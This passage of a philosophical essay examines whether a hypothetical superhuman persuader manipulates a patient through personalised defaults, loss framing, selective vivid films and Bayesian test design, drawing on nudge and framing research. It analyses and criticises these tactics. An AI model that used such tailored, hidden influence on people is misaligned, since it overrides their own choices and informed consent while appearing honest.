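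The default probably held back some people who would otherwise have enrolled at a higher contribution rate. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's warning that, in their simulations, automatic enrolment might lower total savings after only a few years. A default can therefore bring more people into a scheme but leave some of them worse off than if they had had to think about the decision.

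In a 2003 study of organ donation, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Among those told that they were not donors unless they chose to be, 42 percent agreed to donate. The share was 82 percent among those told that they were donors unless they chose not to be, and 79 percent among those who had to choose without a default. Changing the default took one click, so effort can hardly explain the gap. The group without a default answered much like the group who could opt out, which suggests that the opt-in default kept people from what they would otherwise have chosen.

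Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Between about 4 and 28 percent of people had consented to donate in the four countries where they had to opt in, compared with between 86 and nearly 100 percent where they had to opt out. But the second range counts everyone who hadn't objected, including anyone who had never heard of the rule. The difference in actual donations was far smaller. After adjusting for factors such as religion and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16 percent. Some families object even when the register lists a relative as a donor, and some doctors hesitate to rely on a default. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health care needed to collect and transplant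 organs.

Not objecting is weak evidence of agreement. If Ruth doesn't cancel, the service has reason to keep her appointment open, but the nurse should still ask her before giving the treatment.

### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets on defaults, covering 73,675 people. On average, people were more likely to end up with an option when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. Results varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in 10, and the opposite effect in 2.

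Two trained coders also rated how much each study's default relied on each of the three routes. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to carry a recommendation or to represent what people already had, but not when they were harder to leave. This seems to count against the cost-of-leaving model, though Jachimowicz and colleagues caution that the studies rarely varied the effort much, whereas governments sometimes do. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

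A larger dispute concerns how well nudges work in general. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, so an average of published studies can be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence for any average effect was inconclusive. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. But they named defaults as one of the few exceptions to the claim in their title, citing the meta-analysis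 by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

One average for all nudges probably doesn't mean much. The 447 effects include one from a cafeteria study in which customers ate more when staff served larger portions, which has little in common with a reminder to pay a fine. The research-methods blog Data Colada criticised the pooling of such different studies, and Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation is an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91 percent of the observed effects are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies that researchers obtained many negative results and never published them. That may have happened, but the data fit equally well if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Using a method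 without the bell-curve assumption, the same analysis estimates the average of the positive effects at 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60).

That debate doesn't settle how well defaults work. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for publication bias among default studies and found, if anything, that large effects were missing. They say their tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Large effects on enrolment seem real, at least when people would otherwise have to act to enrol. The size of a particular default's effect is much harder to predict.

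Letters that don't set a default seem to have much less effect. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) draws on every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. Across 126 trials with over 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. In the published version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to journals and researchers favouring statistically significant results, a problem that small samples make worse. They left out changes to defaults, which the two units had rarely been able to make. The results are therefore useful for estimating the effect of what Ruth's letter says, but much less useful for estimating the effect of sending an appointment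 with it.

An effect on enrolment can also fade. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in saving, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The policies raised saving by an average of 2.6 percent of income when calculated as in early research, but by only 0.6 percent once Choi and colleagues allowed for what people did later.

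Much of the difference arose because employees who had not been subject to the policies raised their own contributions over time and partly caught up. Others changed jobs before their employer's contributions fully belonged to them, and departing employees withdrew 42 percent of the money in their accounts. Many people also opted out. In a larger group of 21 firms, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first automatic increase, and 29 percent accepted the third. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85 percent.

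Choi and colleagues also describe a model by Choukhmane that resembles the cost-of-leaving model. In it, workers act as if joining a pension plan, leaving it or changtheir contribution cost them $250. This helps explain why new employees who aren't enrolled automatically put off joining until they have more to gain, and why those who are enrolled automatically don't leave. Filling in a form rarely takes $250 worth of time, so the figure probably also reflects other reasons for putting things off.

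If a default for the treatment works as it does for pensions, it would mostly bring forward decisions people would make anyway. That could still be valuable to someone who keeps putting off the appointment because, unlike years without saving, years without treatment may be impossible to make up for.

### A default for each person

So far, the designer has given everyone the same default without knowing how well it will work. Jachimowicz and colleagues note that human designers are often bad at predicting this. The superhuman persuader can predict how well a default will work on each person, and it can adjust other things besides the time needed to cancel.

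Suppose a rule limits that time to one minute. The persuader may still choose whose name appears on Ruth's letter, which day it arrives, and whether it describes the appointment as new or as part of the care she has always had. Any of these could strengthen the implied recommendation or the sense of ownership. No refuser in the example values leaving at more than 60 minutes. If the persuader can find a combination for each of them that offsets an hour's worth of benefit, nobody will cancel, even though cancelling takes only one minute. By Sunstein and Thaler's test of counting who opts out, all 10,000 people would seem content.

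One way to detect this would be to ask a random sample the plain question, with no appointment and no default. About 3 percent would decline, so if a far smaller share cancel their appointments, the opt-out isn't giving people what they would have chosen. The check only works if someone other than the persuader asks the question, or at least controls how it is asked.

Timing may be a particularly effective tool. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly. When people had more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. A persuader could therefore weaken its own default by giving Ruth longer to think, or strengthen it by writing when she is in a hurry. Extra time probably makes less difference when people aren't thinking about the decision at all. Employees, for example,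 have months or years to leave a pension plan, and many never look at the form.

The persuader could also use its predictions to make refusing easier. If it expects Ruth to decline, it can leave her without an appointment and tell her how to get one. If it predicts correctly for 285 of the 300 people who would decline, those 285 don't have to do anything, and the other 15 can cancel in a minute. If it had given everyone an appointment, 295 people would have had to cancel. But it may also leave out some people who would have accepted, and they could lose years of health if they never get round to asking. Still, predicting what Ruth would choose if asked is very different from predicting whether she will bother to cancel.

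In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the title term for personalised, constantly updated nudging. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every driver, including the ambulance driver. Google Maps follows each car and the surrounding traffic, and if a driver ignores a suggested turn, it calculates a new route from the car's current position. Neither forces the driver to do anything, but Yeung thinks hypernudges are extraordinarily powerful because a system can learn from each person's responses and from everyone else's, and a single company can influence millions of people at once. She doubts that telling people about such a system and asking for their consent is enough to make it legitimate.

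Navigation systems are also one of Sunstein's favourite examples of a good nudge, since they help people get where they want to go. Crucially, the driver chooses the destination. If Ruth asks for help with staying healthy into her nineties and then forgets an appointment, a system that books another one is helping her reach her own goal. But if she cancels because she has decided against the treatment, and the system responds by trying a different default, it is steering her toward its goal instead of hers.

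In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers who lack information or whose biases lead them to harm their future selves. Because people care about different things, he wants the engines to be highly personalised and to leave people a lot of freedom. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that they can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while correcting people's mistakes. He acknowledges that self-interested companies might use the same technology to exploit those mistakes.

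The persuader isn't self-interested, so that danger doesn't arise here. But a benevolent choice engine still has to decide what counts as a mistake. If Ruth dislikes depending on the persuader, the engine could treat her dislike as one of her values and leave her alone, or treat it as a bias and set her default to correct for it. She would be equally free to opt out in both cases.

### Whether a default manipulates

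It matters which of the three routes keeps Ruth from cancelling. A minute's effort puts hardly any pressure on her, but having to provide a notarised statement puts on much more, and is difficult to justify unless the service needs to be sure who is cancelling. Even a small effort can be a problem if she believes she should cancel but keeps putting it off. She is then acting against her own better judgment, much like the victims of pressure on Noggle's Mistake Account, and a persuader that chose the default because it expected her to procrastinate would be taking advantage of her procrastination.

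The implied recommendation is easier to defend. If the default expresses the persuader's honest opinion of what is best for Ruth, and she takes it that way, it gives her a reason she can weigh. Stating the recommendation openly would be better, because she could then ask what it is based on. Under the test of faulty beliefs, the default becomes manipulative if the persuader intends her to draw a false conclusion, for example that a doctor has reviewed her records and chosen the appointment for her.

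Relying on a sense of ownership seems harder to justify. People sometimes have good reason to keep what they have, such as plans made around it, but Ruth has no such reason to keep an appointment that arrived yesterday. A persuader that relies on her reluctance to lose the appointment is using a method that would work equally well for a treatment she had good reason to refuse. That fits both Gorin's and Klenk's descriptions of manipulation.

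Personalisation also makes a default harder to see. When everyone gets the same letter, Ruth can read the default in it and discuss it with a neighbour. If the persuader tailors the letter to her, she can see that she has an appointment but not why it was presented this way. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of intent among the features that affect a default's legitimacy, and considers whether more legitimate defaults are less effective. For a personal default, disclosure would have to cover the method too. A letter can easily say "We recommend this treatment", but many people would probably cancel if it added that it was sent in December because they rarely cancel things in December.

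### The charge of treating people like children

Sunstein reports that some opponents of paternalism accuse default rules of treating people "as infants or as objects". Brendan McCord extends the charge to AI in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*. He argues that Sunstein uses only half of John Stuart Mill's case for liberty. Mill thought that people usually know their own circumstances best. An AI might come to know them better, but Mill also thought that people develop their judgment by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. A person who accepts a choice engine's recommendations for ten years may have a better car and better insurance, yet be less able to judge whether the next recommendation is good.

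McCord expects this to reinforce itself. The more often the engine is right, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less practice people get at deciding for themselves. They remain free to opt out but lose the ability to tell when they should. He compares the result to the mild, protective power that Alexis de Tocqueville feared would keep citizens in permanent childhood. He also points out that someone who has learned to defer to a benevolent engine is easy for a manipulative one to exploit.

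He cites as evidence a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48 percent better on practice work but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without it. That finding is relevant to skills people learn through practice, but less relevant to a decision like Ruth's, which most people would make once and then repeat every year without much thought. A default appointment for one treatment is unlikely to damage anyone's judgment. The objection is much stronger if the persuader also sets the defaults for her work, savings and friendships.

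Sunstein's partial answer is that people also choose whether to choose. Someone who finds pensions boring may be glad to leave them to somebody else, and overriding that wish would be paternalistic too. This seems right for people who have actually delegated the decision, but Ruth hasn't, and her failure to cancel a letter doesn't show that she has.

### Making people choose

The obvious alternative is active choice, in which the service asks everyone and preselects neither answer. Nobody starts with an appointment they could lose, and accepting takes as much effort as declining. Thaler and Sunstein themselves favoured this approach for organ donation and, according to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, speculated that it could register as many donors as presumed consent. Johnson and Goldstein's experiment fits that suggestion, since 79 percent of participants agreed to donate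 when they had to choose and 82 percent when they had to opt out.

Active choice takes more time overall. If answering takes a minute, asking everyone takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. Under the one-minute opt-out, 295 people spend a minute each, which is less than five hours in total. But a minute is worth spending to find out what each person wants when fifteen years of health are at stake. Active choice also gives the persuader an accurate count of refusals, which the default does not.

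Some people would rather not decide. Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, argues that requiring an answer from them overrides their wishes and may badly compromise their autonomy. Others don't yet know what they want. Johnson and Goldstein mention that when Virginia required people to choose about organ donation, about 24 percent of the first million asked said they were undecided. The form could therefore include the options "I'd like more time" and "book it for me if you think I should have it". A default is much easier to justify for people who tick the second box, because they have asked for it.

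Active choice also requires a way to get people to answer. A government can refuse to renew a driving licence until the applicant answers a question about organ donation. The persuader has no similar leverage over Ruth unless it withholds something else from her, which would start to look like a threat. Some people won't reply, so they still need a default.

Choosing that default means deciding which error is worse. Without an appointment, someone who wanted the treatment may miss years of health because she didn't open her post. If one is booked, someone who didn't want it may have to turn a nurse away. The first error seems considerably worse if the nurse asks before doing anything and accepts a no, so there is a good case for booking appointments for people who never reply. This reasoning doesn't apply to Ruth, who has replied.

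## Framing a refusal as a loss

Ruth has told the health service that she doesn't want the treatment, so the outcome won't depend on a default. The persuader still has to reply, and it could write, "With the treatment you would gain fifteen healthy years," or "Without the treatment you will lose fifteen healthy years." Both sentences rest on the same forecast, but the second seems more likely to make her reconsider.

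### Survival and mortality figures

The best-known evidence that such wording matters comes from medicine. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery kills some patients straight away but saves more in the long run. Some participants read how many patients would live, and others how many would die.

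| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment, after one year, after five years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 |
| Dead after treatment, after one year, after five years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 |

The two rows contain the same information, but Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18 percent of people chose radiation when they read the survival figures and 44 percent when they read the mortality figures. Experienced doctors were just as susceptible as patients. Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference by arguing that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 percent to zero seems like a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90 to 100 percent. The shift in preference violates a principle they call invariance, that two descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference.

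Their percentages cover 583 of the 1,153 participants. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that, overall, 75 percent chose surgery under the survival wording and 58 percent under the mortality wording, a gap of 17 points instead of 26.

Macchi and Zulato also repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a much larger effect. Of the students who read the survival figures, 81 percent chose surgery, compared with only 20 percent of those who read the mortality figures. But some students complained that the numbers were wrong. They had added up the deaths listed for surgery (10, 32 and 66) and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. The figures are running totals, so the 66 already includes the earlier deaths.

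In a second experiment, Macchi and Zulato told some participants that 10 patients would die during surgery, "22 more" by the end of the first year and "34 more" by the end of the fifth. The framing effect vanished, with 73 percent choosing surgery under the survival wording and 71 percent under the mortality wording. In a third experiment, with 430 people, about half of those who read the original mortality figures thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about one in nine of those who read clearer versions. Misunderstanding may explain a good part of the most famous framing effect in medicine, though Macchi and Zulato acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

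Reviews of the wider literature don't agree very well either. *A systematic review of the effects of positive versus negative framing* covers 12 studies of cancer treatment and finds a consistent effect among people who don't have cancer. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, pooled 35 studies with 16,342 people and concluded that framing may have little if any effect on health consumers. The review includes messages very similar to Ruth's letter, such as telling people that a screening test will prolong their survival or that skipping the test will shorten it.

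The effect can also reverse. Survival figures made surgery look better in the lung cancer experiment, but *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (I.M. Matters, 2011) describes research in which they more than halved the odds that people would judge a new treatment favourably. A persuader that always used the wording best known to work would therefore sometimes put people off. To frame well, it has to predict how each person will read a given sentence.

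### How much more a loss weighs

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, puts numbers on the tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, write the value v of a change x from some reference point as:

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain (zero or more)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss (less than zero)

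The exponent of 0.88 makes each additional unit count slightly less than the one before. The loss weight of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

Suppose the treatment would give someone ten extra healthy years. As a gain, the ten years score 10^0.88, or about 7.6. As a loss, they score −2.25 × 7.6, or about −17.1. For Ruth's fifteen years, the scores are about 10.8 and −24.4.

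Now suppose that this person dislikes needles and yearly appointments, and that these objections weigh 12 on the same scale. The person refuses if the letter describes the years as a gain, which weighs 7.6, but accepts if it describes them as a loss, which weighs 17.1. The frame changes the answer only for people whose objections weigh between 7.6 and 17.1. People with weaker objections accept either way, and people with stronger ones refuse either way.

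A persuader could widen that range by naming the years one at a time. One lost year scores −2.25, so ten separate losses total −22.5, compared with −17.1 for the ten years together. This assumes that the reader doesn't combine the losses, and people often don't combine outcomes even in simple gambles.

These numbers are only illustrative. Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from 25 people choosing between gambles for money, and people may not value years of life the same way. Even for money, the loss weight is uncertain. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955. According to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies of financial lotteries put it at 1.31. With these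 weights, the loss of ten years would score −14.8 or −9.9. At −9.9, the person whose objections weigh 12 would refuse under either wording.

### "Self-harm" as a frame

The formula needs a reference point but doesn't specify one. The gain wording uses Ruth's life without the treatment as the reference point, and the loss wording uses her life with it, much like the two baselines for judging harm.

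*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that when shops charged less for cash than for credit cards, lobbyists for the card industry insisted on calling the difference a cash discount instead of a card surcharge. Both labels fit the same two prices, but "discount" implies that the higher price is normal, and people mind missing a discount less than paying a surcharge.

Calling Ruth's refusal "self-harm" has the same effect as calling the price difference a surcharge. It makes life with the treatment the baseline, so the years she would miss count as a loss. Calling it "turning down a gift" makes those years a forgone gain instead, because the baseline is then life without the treatment.

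Besides picking a baseline, "self-harm" suggests that Ruth is doing something to her body, and it brings to mind people who injure themselves in distress, whom others usually feel they should stop. Whether the phrase is accurate depends on which account of harm is right. Ruth could argue with the counterfactual account if the persuader openly defended it, but if the persuader simply writes "self-harm", she may accept the baseline without noticing that there is another one.

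Sometimes the persuader wouldn't need the word "lose". Kahneman and Tversky mention that an employee can experience a pay rise as a loss if everyone else in the office gets a bigger one. Once all of Ruth's friends have the treatment, a letter that only mentions how many of them are still healthy may make refusing feel like a loss.

### Whether framing is unavoidable

The obvious defence of the persuader is that some influence is unavoidable, which is how Thaler and Sunstein defended the cafeteria director. Even a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to start with one of them. In *For Your Own Good*, Lichtenberg (2016) extends the argument to giving information in general, and concludes that nudging is permissible because it is inevitable and nobody can have a duty to avoid the unavoidable.

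To show that choosing a frame can't be manipulation, the argument has to get from "some wording will influence Ruth" to "the persuader may pick a wording because of how it will influence her". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this step with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He sees a rival for the job standing near the door and deliberately bumps him out just before it closes. The fact that Jones was bound to bump into someone doesn't excuse what he did to his rival.

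Unlike the persuader, Jones is selfish. But suppose he bumps out a stranger with a bad cough because there is a good clinic at that station. Even with this kind motive, the crowding doesn't excuse him. If anything does, it is the good the clinic might do the stranger, which is a different defence from unavoidability.

In *Escaping Paternalism*, which the blog Bet On It quotes at length, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman accept that choice architecture is inevitable but deny that it has to be paternalist. A designer can choose a default because people expect it, because it doesn't assume agreement they haven't explicitly given, or because few people will need to opt out. A designer can also look for the default or frame from which people will infer the least. The persuader could follow any of these policies, except minimizing opt-outs, when it words Ruth's letter. The wording would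 still affect her somewhat, but the persuader wouldn't have chosen it for that effect.

Lichtenberg considers a similar objection from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who think that intentionally shaping someone's choice imposes one person's will on another. She doubts that "imposition" is the right word for an influence people can escape. Even if it is, she argues, the benefits could outweigh the wrong, and governments that refuse to nudge leave people to the influence of companies that sell soft drinks. The last point has less force here, because nobody is trying to persuade Ruth to choose an unhealthy old age. Lichtenberg's other replies may well show that framing is sometimes justified, but a justified influence can still be manipulative.

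### When the persuader foresees every effect

Suppose the persuader drafts a thousand accurate letters and predicts that Ruth will accept the treatment if she reads any of 40 of them and refuse if she reads any of the others. Picking a letter at random gives her a 4 percent chance of accepting, while picking one of the 40 makes it certain that she will accept. The persuader can excuse the 4 percent as unavoidable, because writing to Ruth at all carries some chance of swaying her, but it can't excuse the increase from 4 to 100 percent that way. A human doctor with two drafts and a vague idea of how patients react is far less able to raise a patient's chance of accepting beyond what is unavoidable.

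One could reply that foresight strengthens the argument. Unlike a doctor who doesn't know how wording affects patients, the persuader can't honestly claim not to have decided for Ruth, because it knows what she will answer before it sends anything.

This seems partly right, but foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it. A dentist knows that the drill will hurt but doesn't choose it for that reason. Likewise, the persuader could choose the standard wording knowing that Ruth will refuse. Its foresight also makes one of Rizzo and Whitman's policies much easier to follow, because a human writer can only guess which wording people will read the least into, while the persuader can find the 40 letters and avoid them.

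The case is harder if Ruth would accept after 500 of the letters and refuse after the other 500. Then she may have no answer of her own for the persuader to leave unchanged. Lichtenberg thinks people are often in this position, because their desires conflict and depend partly on what others offer them. The argument is strong here, since any letter the persuader sends will in effect settle the matter. But the persuader could tell Ruth that her answer seems to depend on the wording, show her two of the letters and give her time to work out why they affect her differently.

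If her refusal is settled, a well-chosen letter might still get her signature on a bad afternoon, but she would presumably go back to refusing once she had time to think.

### Whether the loss frame manipulates Ruth

The loss frame fits the hidden-influence account much better than the idea that it literally bypasses Ruth's reasoning, because she reads the letter and thinks about it. She sees the word "lose" but not the word the persuader decided against, and she may never wonder about it. If the letter included both wordings, the influence would be much less hidden, whether or not it still worked.

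Noggle's account is harder to apply. On that account, the loss frame is manipulative if the persuader uses it to make Ruth care about the years more than she should. Prospect theory predicts how heavily the years will weigh under each description, but not how heavily they should. Kahneman and Tversky compare framing effects to perceptual illusions, but one can check an illusion by measuring the lines with a ruler, and there is no similar way to check which frame distorts Ruth's judgment. The loss frame may make people panic, or the gain frame may make them take their future health too lightly.

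The tests that Gorin and Klenk propose give a clearer result because they depend on how the persuader chose the frame. If it wrote "lose" only because that word gets more signatures, it probably manipulated Ruth. The same letter could pass the tests if the persuader chose the word because it believes she has overlooked how much she is giving up.

### Frames as reasons

In his 2019 paper *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to reasons of that kind. He rejects the assumption, shared by many critics and defenders of nudging, that nudges bypass reasoning. On his view, refusing to nudge people can threaten their autonomy because it withholds good reasons from them.

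Levy's view is plausible for some frames. People usually have a reason for choosing one of two equivalent descriptions, and listeners know this. Someone is more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full a minute ago. A surgeon who tells a patient that nine in ten people survive an operation is probably encouraging the patient to have it, and taking the hint isn't irrational.

Macchi and Zulato's results also suggest that people reason about frames. Their participants read the death figures as they would ordinary conversation, in which each new number usually adds something. That was sensible, but it led them to a false total. So a frame can engage someone's reasoning and still be deceptive. A persuader that knew about this mistake and used running totals to frighten people away from an operation would be deceiving them.

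The persuader could use the loss frame to convey, truthfully, that it thinks Ruth is making a serious mistake. But it could also tell her directly by writing, "I strongly recommend the treatment, and I think you would be giving up a great deal." If changing "gain" to "lose" elsewhere in that letter still makes her more likely to accept, the extra effect probably doesn't come from the recommendation, which she already has. Levy's defence then works only if the word gives her some other reason.

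### A vivid but accurate warning

Suppose the persuader sends Ruth a short film of a man with advanced dementia who no longer recognises his daughter. The film is accurate, and the treatment would probably have prevented his illness.

Stories of this kind can move people when arguments don't. Lichtenberg recalls teaching students the arguments on both sides of the death penalty for years, apparently without changing many minds. But after a visiting lawyer simply described one man's appeal against a death sentence, many students rushed up to ask how they could do the same work. Lichtenberg also cites an experiment in which people who saw one hungry girl gave more to charity than people who saw statistics about hunger, either alone or together with the girl.

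The film may well give Ruth a reason. If she has never seen advanced dementia, she can't learn much from a number about what it is like, and fear may be a fitting response to what she learns from the film. If she spent thirty years nursing such patients, she learns almost nothing from the film, and it probably works by upsetting her.

The film can also mislead Ruth without containing anything false. It is accurate about one man, but it doesn't show how likely she is to end up like him. If one person in ten does, and she comes away almost certain that she will, her fear is out of proportion to the risk. The persuader could state the odds at the start of the film, though the charity experiment suggests that numbers may weaken a story's effect as well as correct it. A persuader that left out the odds to preserve that effect would be relying on Ruth to overestimate her risk.

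Accuracy doesn't settle which film to show, either. Lichtenberg notes that a fair discussion of the death penalty would also have to consider the families of murder victims, and that each side can find fitting stories. A film for Ruth's side could show a woman who declined the treatment and died at eighty-four without regretting it. If the persuader would never show that film, its choice looks like advocacy. Advocacy may be acceptable when Ruth recognizes it as advocacy and has asked to see the film.

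### Giving both frames

Kahneman and Tversky advise people to test their preferences by framing a decision in more than one way. The persuader could help Ruth do this by describing the fifteen years both as a gain and as a loss.

Reframing a decision sometimes helps people see it better. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people imagine arriving at a theatre and finding they have lost a ten-dollar ticket. 46 percent would buy another, but 88 percent would still buy a ticket if they had lost ten dollars in cash instead. People who considered the lost cash first became more willing to replace the lost ticket, while considering the ticket first did not change answers about the cash. Seeing both versions apparently let people realise that losing a ticket is much like losing money.

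In other cases, the conflict remains. Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent preferred the certain outcome. Some people gave conflicting answers to the two versions within a few minutes. Even after rereading the problems, they typically wanted both to keep their answers and to be consistent.

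Showing people both frames doesn't necessarily cancel out the framing effect. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality figures leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only the survival figures. Similarly, in an experiment in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, people who read only the negative description found the more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than people who read the positive description or a mixture of both. Perhaps it is seeing only the mortality figures that misleads people, which would fit Macchi and Zulato's explanation. But a persuader that knew about this pattern could offer both frames, appear balanced, and expect much the same result as from the positive frame alone.

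Order and emphasis can also affect a person's choice, even when she hears both sides. Lichtenberg retells a story by the legal scholar William Simon, who as a young lawyer defended a housekeeper, Mrs. Jones, over a minor traffic accident. Simon explained the advantages of a plea deal, then the disadvantages, and ended by saying that the deal wouldn't be "total justice". She was ready to turn it down. A colleague then went through the same considerations in a different order, described the remote risk of jail in slightly more detail, and left out the remark about justice. She took the deal.

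One explanation of such effects is query theory, which holds that people consider the reasons for each option in turn and that the order affects their choice. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) finds that changing the order in which people consider their reasons reduces the effect of a frame from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations, which is still substantial. This suggests that the persuader could ask Ruth to write down her reasons before it gives her any.

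The persuader could also avoid describing the years as a gain or a loss. Kahneman and Tversky mention that business students learn to compare total assets instead of gains and losses, but think this advice is easier to give than to follow. Ruth's letter could read, "Without the treatment, you can expect about fifteen more healthy years. With it, you can expect about thirty." The persuader could toss a coin to decide which sentence comes first.

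## Choosing which truths to tell, and in what order

A letter that avoids both "gain" and "lose" still includes some facts and leaves out others. If the persuader runs the health service's tests, it also decides which facts anyone discovers. If the persuader never lies and Ruth reasons perfectly, it might seem that the persuader can only help her, because it can only give her more true information.

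### A test designed to get a yes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can steer even this listener. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor must honestly report whatever the investigation finds, but can choose which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order.

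To adapt the example to Ruth, suppose the treatment is safe for everyone but works for only 300 out of every 1,000 people with her medical history. The other 700 would go to an appointment every year for nothing. Neither Ruth nor the persuader can tell which group she is in, so both put the chance that it works for her at 0.3. She thinks accepting a useless treatment would be as bad a mistake as refusing a useful one, so she accepts if the chance is at least one half. Without a test, she and everyone like her refuse.

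A perfect test would identify the 300 people in 1,000 whom the treatment suits, and 30 percent would accept. A persuader that only wants acceptances can double that by designing a test that comes back positive for everyone the treatment suits and for three in seven of the others. Then 300 people get a correct positive result and 300 get a false one, so a positive result means an even chance that the treatment is suitable, which is just enough for Ruth to accept. Now 60 percent accept, half of them mistakenly because the treatment doesn't suit them.

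| Test, for 1,000 people like Ruth | Accept | Accept by mistake | Refuse by mistake | Decide correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| Perfect test | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| False positive for 3 in 7 of those it doesn't suit | 600 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| False positive for 4 in 7 of those it doesn't suit | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 |

In the last row, the persuader has overreached. There are now 700 positive results, but the treatment still suits only 300 people, so a positive result means a 43 percent chance that it suits the person, and everyone refuses.

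Ruth knows exactly how the persuader designed the test, and why. The test still works because good reasoning restricts only the average of people's beliefs. Averaged over all the possible results, the chance Ruth assigns after the test has to equal the 0.3 she started with. With the three-in-seven test, 60 percent of people end up at one half and 40 percent at zero, which averages 0.3. The persuader loses nothing by moving 400 people from 0.3 down to zero, because they would have refused anyway, and this allows the other 600 to move up to one half. Raising anyone's confidence above one half would gain the persuader nothing.

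More generally, if the starting chance is p and people accept only if the chance is at least some higher value t, the persuader can get at most a share p/t of them to accept. At that maximum, a share 1 − t of those who accept will be mistaken. If Ruth required a chance of 0.75, at most 40 percent would accept, and a quarter of them would be mistaken.

People decide correctly exactly as often with the three-in-seven test as without it. The test helps 300 people who would have missed a useful treatment and sends another 300 to pointless appointments. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern when a firm designs a free trial. The trial that produces the most sales separates customers who are sure the product isn't for them from customers who are only just willing to buy it. A car salesman might tell some people not to buy a particular car because this makes the others trust him more. The persuader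 could likewise truthfully mention the 400 people it turned away as a sign of its honesty, but those negative results also make the false positives convincing.

### When a persuader has a reason to blur the test

A persuader that wants only what Ruth would want cares about the last column of the table, so it chooses the perfect test. A persuader that wants acceptances has a reason to make the test less informative.

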